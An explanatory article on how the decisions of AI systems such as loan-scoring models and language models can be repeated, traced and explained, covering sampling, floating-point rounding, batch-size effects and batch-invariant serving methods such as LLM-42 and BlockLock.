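# Explaining and Reproducing the Decisions of Deterministic and Stochastic AI Systems

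## What it means to repeat, trace and explain an AI decision

Banks, employers and hospitals use AI systems to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or whom to interview. Some of these systems are deterministic, meaning that the same stated inputs always produce the same output. Others are stochastic, meaning that they draw the output from a probability distribution. They usually do this with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long stream of numbers that look random. Someone who challenges a decision may want to see it repeated, learn how it came about, or hear a reason for it, and a system may be able to provide one of these without the others.

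A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through more layers of similar arithmetic to produce a result. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the results are close to the right ones. The weights then normally stay fixed while the network is in use.

A language model is a neural network for text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and its vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The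 decoder can either always take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding and is what a "temperature" setting of zero usually means, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities.

### One application, three systems

In an invented example, three systems process the same loan application. The applicant spends 43 percent of income on debt payments and has one late payment on file.

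System A is a short list of rules. It denies an application if the file shows an unpaid default, denies it if debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, and otherwise approves it. It denies the applicant under the second rule.

System B is a neural network that turns the file into a single score, an estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank denies any application that scores 0.5 or above. This one scores 0.5001, so B denies it too.

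System C is a language model. It receives the file and the bank's lending instructions as text, writes a paragraph of reasoning, and then samples a verdict. Given that paragraph, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "deny" and 0.4 to "approve". On the day in question, it sampled "deny".

C is realistic. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the same prompt five times on the same day. The prompt asked whether the paperwork for a device met a requirement on how many meters and measurements a study should include. In two runs, the model cited different studies in the same document and reached opposite labels. In the other three, it answered that it could not determine whether the paperwork met the requirement.

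### A decision as a function

One formula covers all three systems:

*y* = *F*(*x*, *w*, *c*, *s*, *r*, *e*)

Here *y* is the output, *x* is the application file, and *w* is the model's weights or, in the case of A, the rules. The context *c* is whatever else reaches the model along with the file, such as the bank's instructions or documents that a search tool has fetched. The settings *s* include B's threshold and C's temperature, and *r* is the random draws. The computing environment *e* consists of the chips, the software versions, the precision of the arithmetic, and sometimes other customers' requests that the machine is processing at the same time.

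A and B use no random draws, so *r* is empty for them. C does use random draws, but its decisions can still be repeated. To pick a verdict, its decoder takes the next number between 0 and 1 from a generator. For example, a number below 0.6 might mean "deny" and any other number "approve". The generator is a deterministic program, so if it produced 0.37 the first time, it will produce 0.37 again after the same seed and the same number of earlier draws, and the verdict will again be "deny".

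The earlier draws matter because C used one for each token of its paragraph. They repeat as well, as Hydari and Iqbal argue token by token. If two runs have the same weights and the same text so far, they compute the same probabilities. The same draw then picks the same token, so the two texts still match when the next token is chosen. The output is "a deterministic function of its inputs" when the generator's state, the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed. Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial includes a script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, samples from each with the same seed, and checks that the two token sequences are identical.

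Two runs that agree on all six letters cannot differ, because the letters are defined to cover anything that could make them differ. In practice, it may not be possible to hold all six fixed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) gives a long list of things to record for an exact rerun, but describes them as necessary controls that do not guarantee one, since some operation on the machine may itself be nondeterministic. The environment is the hardest of the six to specify. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026), an experiment on the arithmetic behind automated decisions, did not identify the order in which the chip added up its sums for any run on a graphics processor, and that order can affect the last digits of a score.

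The formula also shows that "deterministic" always means deterministic relative to some list of inputs. B is deterministic given the file, the weights, the context, the settings and the environment, but not given the file alone, which is all the applicant can see. If the applicant submits the identical file a month later and is approved, the result looks random to an outsider, although nothing in the system is random.

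The bank may have changed the model's weights. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) fitted a simple credit model (a logistic regression, roughly a single weighted sum) on 5,808 real credit records, then refitted it on 7,745 with the same code and cut-offs. The two versions were equally accurate for practical purposes, and each was perfectly repeatable on its own. Yet they assigned different actions to 23 of 1,937 applications that neither had trained on. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which changed a denial to a referral because the cut-off for denial was 0.55. Someone who did not know about the refit could not have told this change from chance.

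Or the environment may have changed while the weights stayed the same. "Weights, inputs and a threshold do not fix the decision function," Zhang and Chu write. One of their test systems, a small neural network closely related to B, scored 69,370 Californian mortgage applications. A faster, less precise arithmetic mode on NVIDIA chips changed one of its decisions, and the default mode of Apple's machine-learning software changed six. When they used a language model as a scorer, without sampling, 23 mortgage decisions changed on one NVIDIA chip and 21 on another, and the two sets of applications only partly overlapped.

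These numbers are very small, and there were no changes under strict arithmetic. A decision can flip only if the error in the score is at least as large as the score's distance from the threshold. For the small network under NVIDIA's coarser mode, every flip was within about 0.0002 of the threshold. B's applicant, at 0.5001, is within that range. So a gap in the record of *e* is a risk almost only for borderline applicants, while a gap in the record of *w* affected more than one applicant in a hundred in Han's figures.

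### Three levels of reproduction

People who ask for a "reproducible" decision want different things. Verma distinguishes three levels of reproducibility and holds that the word is incomplete unless the speaker names the level and its test.

| Level | What has to match | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise reproduction | Every bit of the result | Does this computation, run again, give exactly this output? |
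| Same-decision reproduction | The verdict, though wording or low-order digits may differ | Would this applicant get the same verdict again? |
| Distributional reproduction | How often each outcome occurs over many runs | Does the system still deny a file like this as often as it did? |

Forensic investigators and engineers hunting a bug need bitwise repeatability. A lender that must treat like cases alike needs the same verdict each time, even if the wording around it changes. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) describes a bank that must demonstrate to regulators that identical customer profiles produce identical credit decisions. Researchers who report how a sampling system behaves mostly need stable frequencies.

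System C shows that a system can be reproducible at one level and not at another. When C is rerun from the end of its paragraph without the old seed, it repeats the denial with probability 0.6, and two fresh runs agree with each other only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). Over a thousand fresh runs, however, about 600 should be denials, and a count outside roughly 570 to 630 would be grounds for suspecting that something had changed. C therefore reproduces its distribution of decisions closely but often fails to reproduce the original decision. With the old seed restored, all thousand runs return "deny", and an investigator who saw only those runs would not learn that "approve" had a probability of 0.4.

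*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that the distribution of outputs is what matters for many scientific and safety questions, and that identical strings are neither necessary nor sufficient. That seems right for estimating how often a system fails, but it offers little reassurance to an applicant, who receives only one output.

Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays stable, even without sampling. Verma tested prefix caching, a common speed-up that reuses earlier computation when prompts begin the same way, on three language models with greedy decoding. It changed the generated text on 34 to 47 percent of school mathematics problems. Average accuracy hardly changed, but between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of the answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. These models would probably have met Verma's middle level, which requires a score to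 stay within tolerance over a whole test set. Same-decision reproduction is stricter because it checks each case separately, and it is the relevant standard when each case is a person.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) also lists reconstructing the evidence that justified each decision as an option when a strict rerun is impossible or pointless. This is a form of tracing and does not repeat anything.

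### Tracing, auditing and explaining

Tracing a decision means establishing what happened: which file went in, which version of the model ran, which number the random number generator supplied, and what came out. This is done from the decision record, which is everything the organisation stored about that decision.

To audit a decision is to judge whether what happened is what should have happened. Under the standard definition, given on the European Union Agency for Railways' page *Audit*, an auditor gathers objective evidence and determines how far it meets set criteria. The criteria come from outside the system. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) mentions published standards, an organisation's own policies, and statutes and regulations.

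Explaining a decision means saying why it had this outcome rather than another. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. People have long disagreed about what else a good explanation needs, especially when chance affected the result.

Official and legal sources divide the subject differently. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards institute's risk management framework, transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" and interpretability covers "why". *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, uses transparency to mean telling people that they are dealing with AI. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the ICO, the British data regulator, separates explanations of how an organisation governs its system from explanations of a particular outcome. These labels overlap and conflict, so it is safer to go by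 the question someone is asking.

For system A, the trace provides most of the explanation. The record shows that the second rule fired because 43 is more than 40, which is why the system denied the application. The denial could still be wrong. If the bank's written policy sets the limit at 45 percent and an employee typed 40, A's decision fails the audit even though it is perfectly repeatable and has a complete trace and a faithful explanation.

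System B repeats its decisions just as well, at least while its environment stays the same. Zhang and Chu ran their small tabular models twice under every arithmetic setting and got byte-identical scores each time. The trace is also complete, since an engineer could print out every multiplication. But their mortgage network passes 538 numbers through layers of 256 and 128 units, using roughly 170,000 weights, and a printout of that arithmetic would not explain its decision to anyone. B is opaque because it does so much arithmetic and its individual weights have no plain meaning, and repeatability does not change that. B is a neural network with no probabilistic step, so Debevoise is wrong to claim that the outputs of neural networks are probabilistic and *therefore* defy step-by-step tracing, and that the same input will mostly give similar but different results.

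System C, by contrast, gives a verdict that varies, but it leaves a paragraph in plain English that looks like an explanation. The paragraph does not contain the number 0.37 or the fact that 0.7 would have meant approval. Whether it even includes what pushed the odds to 0.6 is unknown and would need separate tests. Han put 32 invented financial cases repeatedly to a commercial model, Claude Opus 5. In 959 of 960 runs, the model returned its usual verdict for the case. In the remaining run, a clear credit approval became a referral, supported by a defensible remark about a single delinquency. A reviewer who had only that run on file would have found nothing odd in it. One run in 960 is too few to give a rate, as Han points out, but it shows that a sensible text can accompany an outlier.

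Repetition is also no substitute for an audit. Han also gave 32 real credit applications to a small language model with the temperature at zero. The model reproduced its complete output byte for byte every time, but it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the earlier credit model had denied. Any monitoring scheme that scored only repeatability would have given this system a perfect score.

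In practice, however, the three tasks depend on one another. The applicant whose score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488 needs a reason for the original denial, and the refitted model cannot provide one because its score does not lead to a denial. Han had kept the old version, so it could be rerun to test the stated reasons one at a time. Three separate changes, each to a single factor, all brought the score below 0.55 and turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

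## Why the same input can produce different outputs

An output can change even when the file, weights, context and settings stay the same. In the formula *y* = *F*(*x*, *w*, *c*, *s*, *r*, *e*), the remaining sources of variation are the random draws *r*, which engineers add on purpose, and the computing environment *e*, whose effects are unintended. A single call to system C involves both.

### Drawing a token on purpose

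To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of coming next when C reaches the end of its paragraph: "deny", with a logit of 0.405, and "approve", with a logit of 0. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the decoder turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At temperature 1, exp(0.405) is 1.5 and exp(0) is 1, so "deny" has a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6, and "approve" has 0.4. At temperature 0.5, dividing by *T* doubles the logits, and the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 2 they are 0.55 and 0.45. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so adding 10 to both would not change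 them. A temperature below 1 widens that gap, and a temperature above 1 narrows it.

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special case and decodes greedily. Hydari and Iqbal note that if two tokens tie exactly, the software typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

The decoder can make the draw with one random number, as when C drew 0.37 and denied the application. Another way to make the same draw is Gumbel-max sampling, which gives every token its own random number *g*ᵢ, called the noise, and picks the token with the largest value of *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, so the decoder gets each *g*ᵢ by taking a number *u* between 0 and 1 from the generator and computing −ln(−ln *u*).

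Suppose in another run C draws noise of 0.1 for "deny" and 0.9 for "approve". At temperature 1 the totals are 0.505 and 0.9, so the verdict is "approve", even though "deny" had the higher logit. With the same noise at temperature 0.5, the totals are 0.455 and 0.45, so the verdict is "deny".

This procedure gives the same frequencies as softmax. "Approve" wins when its noise exceeds the noise for "deny" by more than 0.405 ÷ *T*. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws exceeds a number *d* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*d*)), which for *d* = 0.405 is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4. Gumbel-max also separates the scores from the random noise, so anyone who knows that the noise was 0.1 and 0.9 can work out that C would have denied the application at temperature 1 if the logit for "deny" had been above 0.8.

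A seed fixes the noise just as it fixed the draw of 0.37. Noise values of 0.1 and 0.9 come from generator outputs of about 0.40 and 0.67, and reusing the seed produces those outputs again. But the seed does not affect the logits, which a hosted service can compute slightly differently the next time. Some providers let customers set a seed but promise only their best effort at repeating the output.

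### Rounding and the order of addition

Greedy decoding uses no random draws, yet language models at temperature zero often give different answers to the same prompt. The reason starts with how computers store fractions. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, like scientific notation, and the chip rounds the result of each addition to fit.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show how the order of addition can change the result. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the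 same answer for these numbers, but the order can still matter for others.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals. A model computes each logit through a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms, so regrouping the terms can easily change the logit's last digits.

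Parallel processing of floating-point numbers is not enough to make results vary. Many engineers blame it because a graphics chip's many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, which they assume makes the order of the additions unpredictable too. But when Horace He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

The diagnosis is right for programs that use atomic additions. In an atomic addition, many cores add their numbers to one shared total, and the hardware guarantees that every number is added, but not the order. The rounding depends on the order in which the cores finish, so two runs with identical inputs can give different results. Programmers can usually avoid this with little loss of speed by letting one core do a whole sum, or by splitting the sum into pieces and combining them in a set order. According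 to Thinking Machines, the computation that turns text into logits typically contains no atomic additions. Atomic additions remain mainly in a few other operations, including one that some software uses when training language models.

As an example of the incomplete diagnosis, He quotes a passage that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. The disagreement is about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues' measurements still hold, because they changed the hardware and batch size deliberately.

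### Other customers' requests

He instead attributes the differences to batch size. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch because the chip can handle many almost as quickly as one. When a batch is large, each core can take one request and do all its sums. When a batch is small, most cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up their partial totals at the end. This groups the same terms differently, which changes the rounding. For very small batches, the software may also switch to other chip instructions, which add in a different order.

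He showed this by multiplying a single row of numbers by a matrix, once on its own and once as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results differed, but each stayed the same when he repeated the calculation. The computation was deterministic, but it lacked batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on how many others are processed with it.

Batch size in turn depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. If C runs on a shared server, an applicant's verdict could depend on how many other people are using the service at the time, because the number of requests can change the rounding. The content of those requests does not leak into the applicant's. Hydari and Iqbal add that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the choice of sub-network can also interact with what else is in the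 batch.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

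That experiment used one prompt and one model. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, the source of the earlier example about meters and measurements, Ryosuke Suzuki ran a similar comparison on a task closer to a real decision. Using eight simultaneous senders, he sent each of 70 prompts five times to an open model on his own server. With ordinary software, the output varied for 58 of the 70 prompts, and for 5 of them the label itself changed, for instance from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". With batch-invariant software, each prompt produced the same output all five times. Only the software differed, so this is strong evidence for He's diagnosis, at least for that server. The cause is harder to identify from outside a commercial service, because the provider may also be using different chips or software versions from one call to the next.

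### How a last digit becomes a different answer

Most rounding errors have no visible effect. With greedy decoding, an error changes the output only if it changes which token has the highest logit, which requires the top two to be nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report an example. In one run, the leading candidates for the next token were "know", at 49.75 percent, and "have", at 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65 percent and "know" at 46.64 percent, so the decoder chose "have", and every later token was generated from different preceding text.

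To measure the effect, they ran four small language models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations, which combined two types of NVIDIA chip, two or four chips at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, varied across the configurations.

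| Number format | Bits for the fraction | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 percentage points |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 percentage points |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 |

These are standard deviations, so the best and worst configurations were more than 9.15 points apart. The test is also very short, with each problem worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16. As in Verma's tests, average accuracy was stable even though the text often changed. On more than 90 percent of the MATH500 problems, the twelve configurations did not all produce the same text in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

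Long reasoning amplifies small errors because each token is another chance for a near tie. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 100-token answer would then have a 1 percent chance of containing a change, and a 10,000-token answer would have a 63 percent chance. Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the ordinary models up to 2,048. They found that the reasoning models' top two candidate tokens were often very close. On AIME'24 in BF16, the two ordinary models had standard deviations below 2 points, compared with 4.60 for the second reasoning model.

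*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probability of each candidate token varied across 50 runs. It tested four models on four types of chip, running each test question alongside randomly chosen others. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied the most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip, and for versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

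The logits, however, moved about equally everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With two candidates, a small shift in the gap between their logits changes the probability *p* by roughly *p* × (1 − *p*) times the shift. If the gap grows by 0.1, a token at 0.99 rises only to 0.991, while C's "deny" rises from 0.6 to about 0.62. C's verdict is therefore in the range where rounding changes probabilities most. The old seed would still repeat the denial, since its draw of 0.37 is below both 0.6 and 0.62. If the draw had been 0.61, the same seed would have produced "approve" at 0.6 and "deny" at 0.62.

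The paragraph C writes before its verdict is another source of instability. The probability of 0.6 holds only given that paragraph, which may contain several hundred tokens. Some of those tokens had alternatives that were about as likely. If one of them changes, C may write about the low income instead of the late payment and arrive at quite different logits for the verdict. System B computes only one score, so it has no intermediate text that could change its result.

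Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mostly because of how often the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied and how long the answers are. They suggest that an engineer could therefore estimate how prone a model is to varying outputs from the probabilities in a single run. They saw more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones. The experiments differed, since Fu and colleagues used one chip and varied the other requests in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues varied the number of chips. Neither result justifies a general rule that small batches are safer.

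### How often verdicts change in practice

A customer sees intended and unintended variation mixed together. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this mixture on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times, using the providers' default settings. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to get all four questions in a group right on four tries each.

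Much of that drop comes from asking four different questions. When the same five models were asked one unchanged question four times, they answered correctly all four times in 94 to 97.5 percent of cases, only 0.3 to 1.9 points below their single-try scores. One model with 96.8 percent single-try accuracy got all four right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with the 88 percent expected if its errors were random. The best models' errors are therefore concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on groups to questions a model always got wrong and half to questions it got right only sometimes.

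Models acting as judges show the same unevenness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small and now dated OpenAI models repeatedly chose the better of two answers at temperature 1. They reversed themselves about 14 percent of the time on average, but only 4 to 6 percent of the time on the median question, and never on roughly three in ten questions. The average rate is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for any one question.

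*Decision models* are much steadier. They return a choice together with a probability, which makes them closer to B than to C. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five such models over the internet. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96 percent of them, although the probabilities usually changed slightly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one decision model five times on a chemistry test set, and about 3 percent of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on a case where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5, as one would expect for a score near a threshold.

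Legal disputes offer many more close calls. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on 500 US appeals on which the judges had split. It asked each model 20 times, at temperature zero, which party should win each case. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, so a hard case was not enough by itself to make a model's answers unstable. These models are now obsolete, and the questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the percentages don't show how often answers would vary in routine work today.

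Suzuki's medical device study is a better guide to current commercial services. In October 2026 he tested seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each through two routes, such as the maker's own service and another company's cloud. He sent all fourteen combinations the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days. None returned identical output for every prompt, and twelve changed at least one label. Within a single day, labels changed on 0 to 18 of the 70 prompts. The quoted evidence was less stable than the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 prompts and cited different passages on 23.

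Customers could not have prevented this by setting the temperature to zero. Eight of the fourteen combinations rejected that setting, and the four from Google accepted it but ignored it. The remaining two both used Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at zero. It changed its label on 4 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

When Suzuki reduced reasoning to the minimum, where the service allowed it, the number of prompts with changed labels rose in seven of eight combinations. For one OpenAI model, it rose from 14 to 42. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning generally made models more reliable. Yuan and colleagues showed that long reasoning makes the *text* diverge, but this is consistent with the other findings because different chains of reasoning can reach the same verdict, and may do so more often when a model reasons for longer.

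Suzuki works for a company that sells a reproducible alternative, which gives him an interest in finding instability. But his test was more likely to miss instability than to exaggerate it, because five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above about 45 percent per run. A one-day test would have missed the instability in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For each prompt, the model gave the same label in all five runs within a day, but the label changed between the first and second days for one prompt through one route and two prompts through the other.

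## Making a neural network repeat its output exactly

The server's operator can remove most of the unintended variation by fixing the order in which the chip adds numbers, shrinking the rounding errors, checking each stretch of output and redoing any part that changed, or keeping the workload in a constant shape. The operator can also leave the software unchanged and log enough about the workload to repeat the arithmetic later. These methods all act on the computing environment *e*. System C also needs a seed for its random draws.

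### One order of addition

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip. In a typical language model, three kinds of kernel add up many numbers: normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size; matrix multiplication; and attention, which lets each token use information from the tokens before it. Thinking Machines rewrote all three so that they always add numbers in the same groups, regardless of how many requests are in the batch.

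Normalisation was the easiest operation to make repeatable. A single core adds up all of one token's numbers. With a small batch, the simplest fix is to leave the spare cores idle instead of splitting the sums among them, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

Matrix multiplication software usually chooses among many kernels based on the size of the matrices. Thinking Machines compiled one kernel and used it for every size. This made multiplication about 20 percent slower than with NVIDIA's library, and the slowdown was greatest at very small batch sizes.

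Attention is harder because the work has to be split between cores. To generate one token, the model must process stored entries for all the earlier tokens, perhaps thousands of them, which would take a single core too long. Ordinary software divides the entries evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy. It might cut 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 another, with different rounding. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, 1,000 entries are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

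The kernel must also divide the entries into blocks the same way whether the server has just computed them or stored them earlier. Suppose it uses blocks of 32 and has 80 stored entries and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored entries and two for the new ones, but all 128 together fill exactly four. Thinking Machines avoided this mismatch by adding the new entries to the stored ones before attention begins.

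With these kernels, the company got 1,000 identical answers about Richard Feynman. To measure the slowdown, it sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to a smaller model on one chip. The job took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have batch-invariant modes. SGLang's mode builds on the Thinking Machines kernels (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured SGLang's mode with an 8-billion-weight model, and *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) measured vLLM's with a model of similar size.

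| Measured by | Test | Ordinary mode | Batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, median time per request at 12 requests a second | 2.15 seconds | 4.64 seconds |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, median time per request at 18 requests a second | 2.84 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, total output for 11 simultaneous requests | 931 tokens a second | 415 tokens a second |
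| Qi and colleagues | vLLM, four requests of 64 output tokens each | 0.87 seconds | 2.03 seconds |

In the test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 slowed down because they shared the same kernels. The slowdown was smaller when SGLang had all its requests in advance, with throughput falling by 24 to 36 percent.

DeepSeek reports a much smaller slowdown. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels for training and use "with minimal performance overhead", including a pair of attention kernels that add negligible overhead when generating text. Each side has an interest in the result, since Gond's and Qi's groups propose rival methods and DeepSeek is describing its own product. But the results may be compatible if most of the slowdown comes from unoptimized code rather than the fixed order itself. Gond and colleagues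 found that the Thinking Machines matrix kernel reached 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's, and they attributed part of the gap to newer chip features that the Thinking Machines kernel does not use.

Support for these modes has widened. According to an early edition of vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the mode required NVIDIA H- or B-series chips. vLLM now lists NVIDIA chips from the A100's generation onward, several AMD and Intel chips, and dozens of tested models, though it still labels the mode a beta, which seems fair. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found in a student seminar report, *Batch-invariance*, that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant under vLLM's first version, although they did not try the model its developers had used. A blog post, *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, describes one of vLLM's own tests, which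 failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chips with the mode on but passed on other hardware. Operators therefore have to test their own combination of model, chip and software.

### Smaller rounding errors

Batch-invariant kernels make rounding errors the same on every run but don't shrink them. Yuan and colleagues instead reduce the errors by computing in FP32, whose steps are 65,536 times finer than BF16's, so rounding changes the outcome of far fewer near ties. Running a model entirely in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time required.

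LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts each set to FP32 just before the chip multiplies by it. All the arithmetic runs in FP32, but only one set of weights at a time takes up the extra space. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32 but probably saves little time, since the arithmetic is the same. On MATH500, the text differed between configurations on fewer than 3.4 percent of problems, nearly as few as with full FP32.

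Higher precision, unlike a batch-invariant kernel, also helps when the hardware changes, as it did between Yuan and colleagues' configurations. But it does not deliver bitwise reproduction, because the last digits of the logits still vary and a near tie occasionally flips. It is better suited to same-decision reproduction, especially for a system like B, which compares a single score with a threshold. Errors in the seventh digit would not change the decision for B's applicant, whose score is 0.5001.

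### Checking the output and redoing part of it

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server generate text in the ordinary, unrepeatable way and then corrects it. This works because rounding rarely changes a token, and most kernels change the order in which they add numbers only when the *shape* of their input (the number of rows and columns) changes.

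When a request needs a repeatable answer, the server first generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, batching the request with whatever else has arrived. Before releasing them, it runs the model over all of them again in one checking pass. The server pads this pass with dummy tokens to a fixed length, so the pass always adds numbers in the same order. If the two sets of tokens agree, the server releases them. If they first differ at, say, the twentieth token, it keeps the first nineteen, takes the twentieth from the checking pass, discards the rest and resumes from there.

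Even when the fast run and the checking pass produce the same tokens, their stored attention entries may differ in the last digits, and those differences could change a later token. LLM-42 therefore overwrites the fast run's entries with those from the checking pass.

The check is fast because the model can process many known tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one by one. Checking longer stretches makes the server regenerate more tokens, because after an early mismatch it has to discard everything that follows. When Gond and colleagues checked 32 tokens at a time, the server had to regenerate 6.8 percent of its tokens, compared with 46 percent when they checked 256 at a time. Very short stretches waste the chip's capacity, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together.

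In the test with eleven requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 in ordinary mode and 415 in SGLang's batch-invariant mode. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's mode on every bulk workload except one, on which it was 6 percent slower. A bank could request repeatable answers for loan decisions but not for its customer chat.

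LLM-42 is a prototype. The checking pass briefly stalls every request on the server, and the system cannot reuse stored entries between requests that begin with the same text. This would be a real drawback for C, whose prompts all begin with the same lending instructions. Gond and colleagues confirmed that outputs repeat on several models but measured speed on only one.

### A batch of constant shape

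BlockLock uses the same fact about shapes but needs no second pass. In its main mode, every batch has the same number of rows, all of the same width. The software pads shorter prompts to that width and masks the padding so the model ignores it. The protected request is always in the same row. The requests in the other rows can change, but the kernels always process a table of the same size, so they add numbers in the same order.

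Qi and colleagues ran each protected request ten times with different neighbours and compared every pair of runs. They used greedy decoding on five models and three types of NVIDIA chip. With ordinary padding, which stretches every row to the length of the longest prompt, only 52.6 percent of the pairs had identical text. BlockLock produced identical text in every pair. On vLLM, BlockLock added between 5 and 7 percent to the running time, while the batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

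A model's decision changes less often than its text. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to choose an action for another program to carry out, and the chosen action changed with the shape of the batch in two of them.

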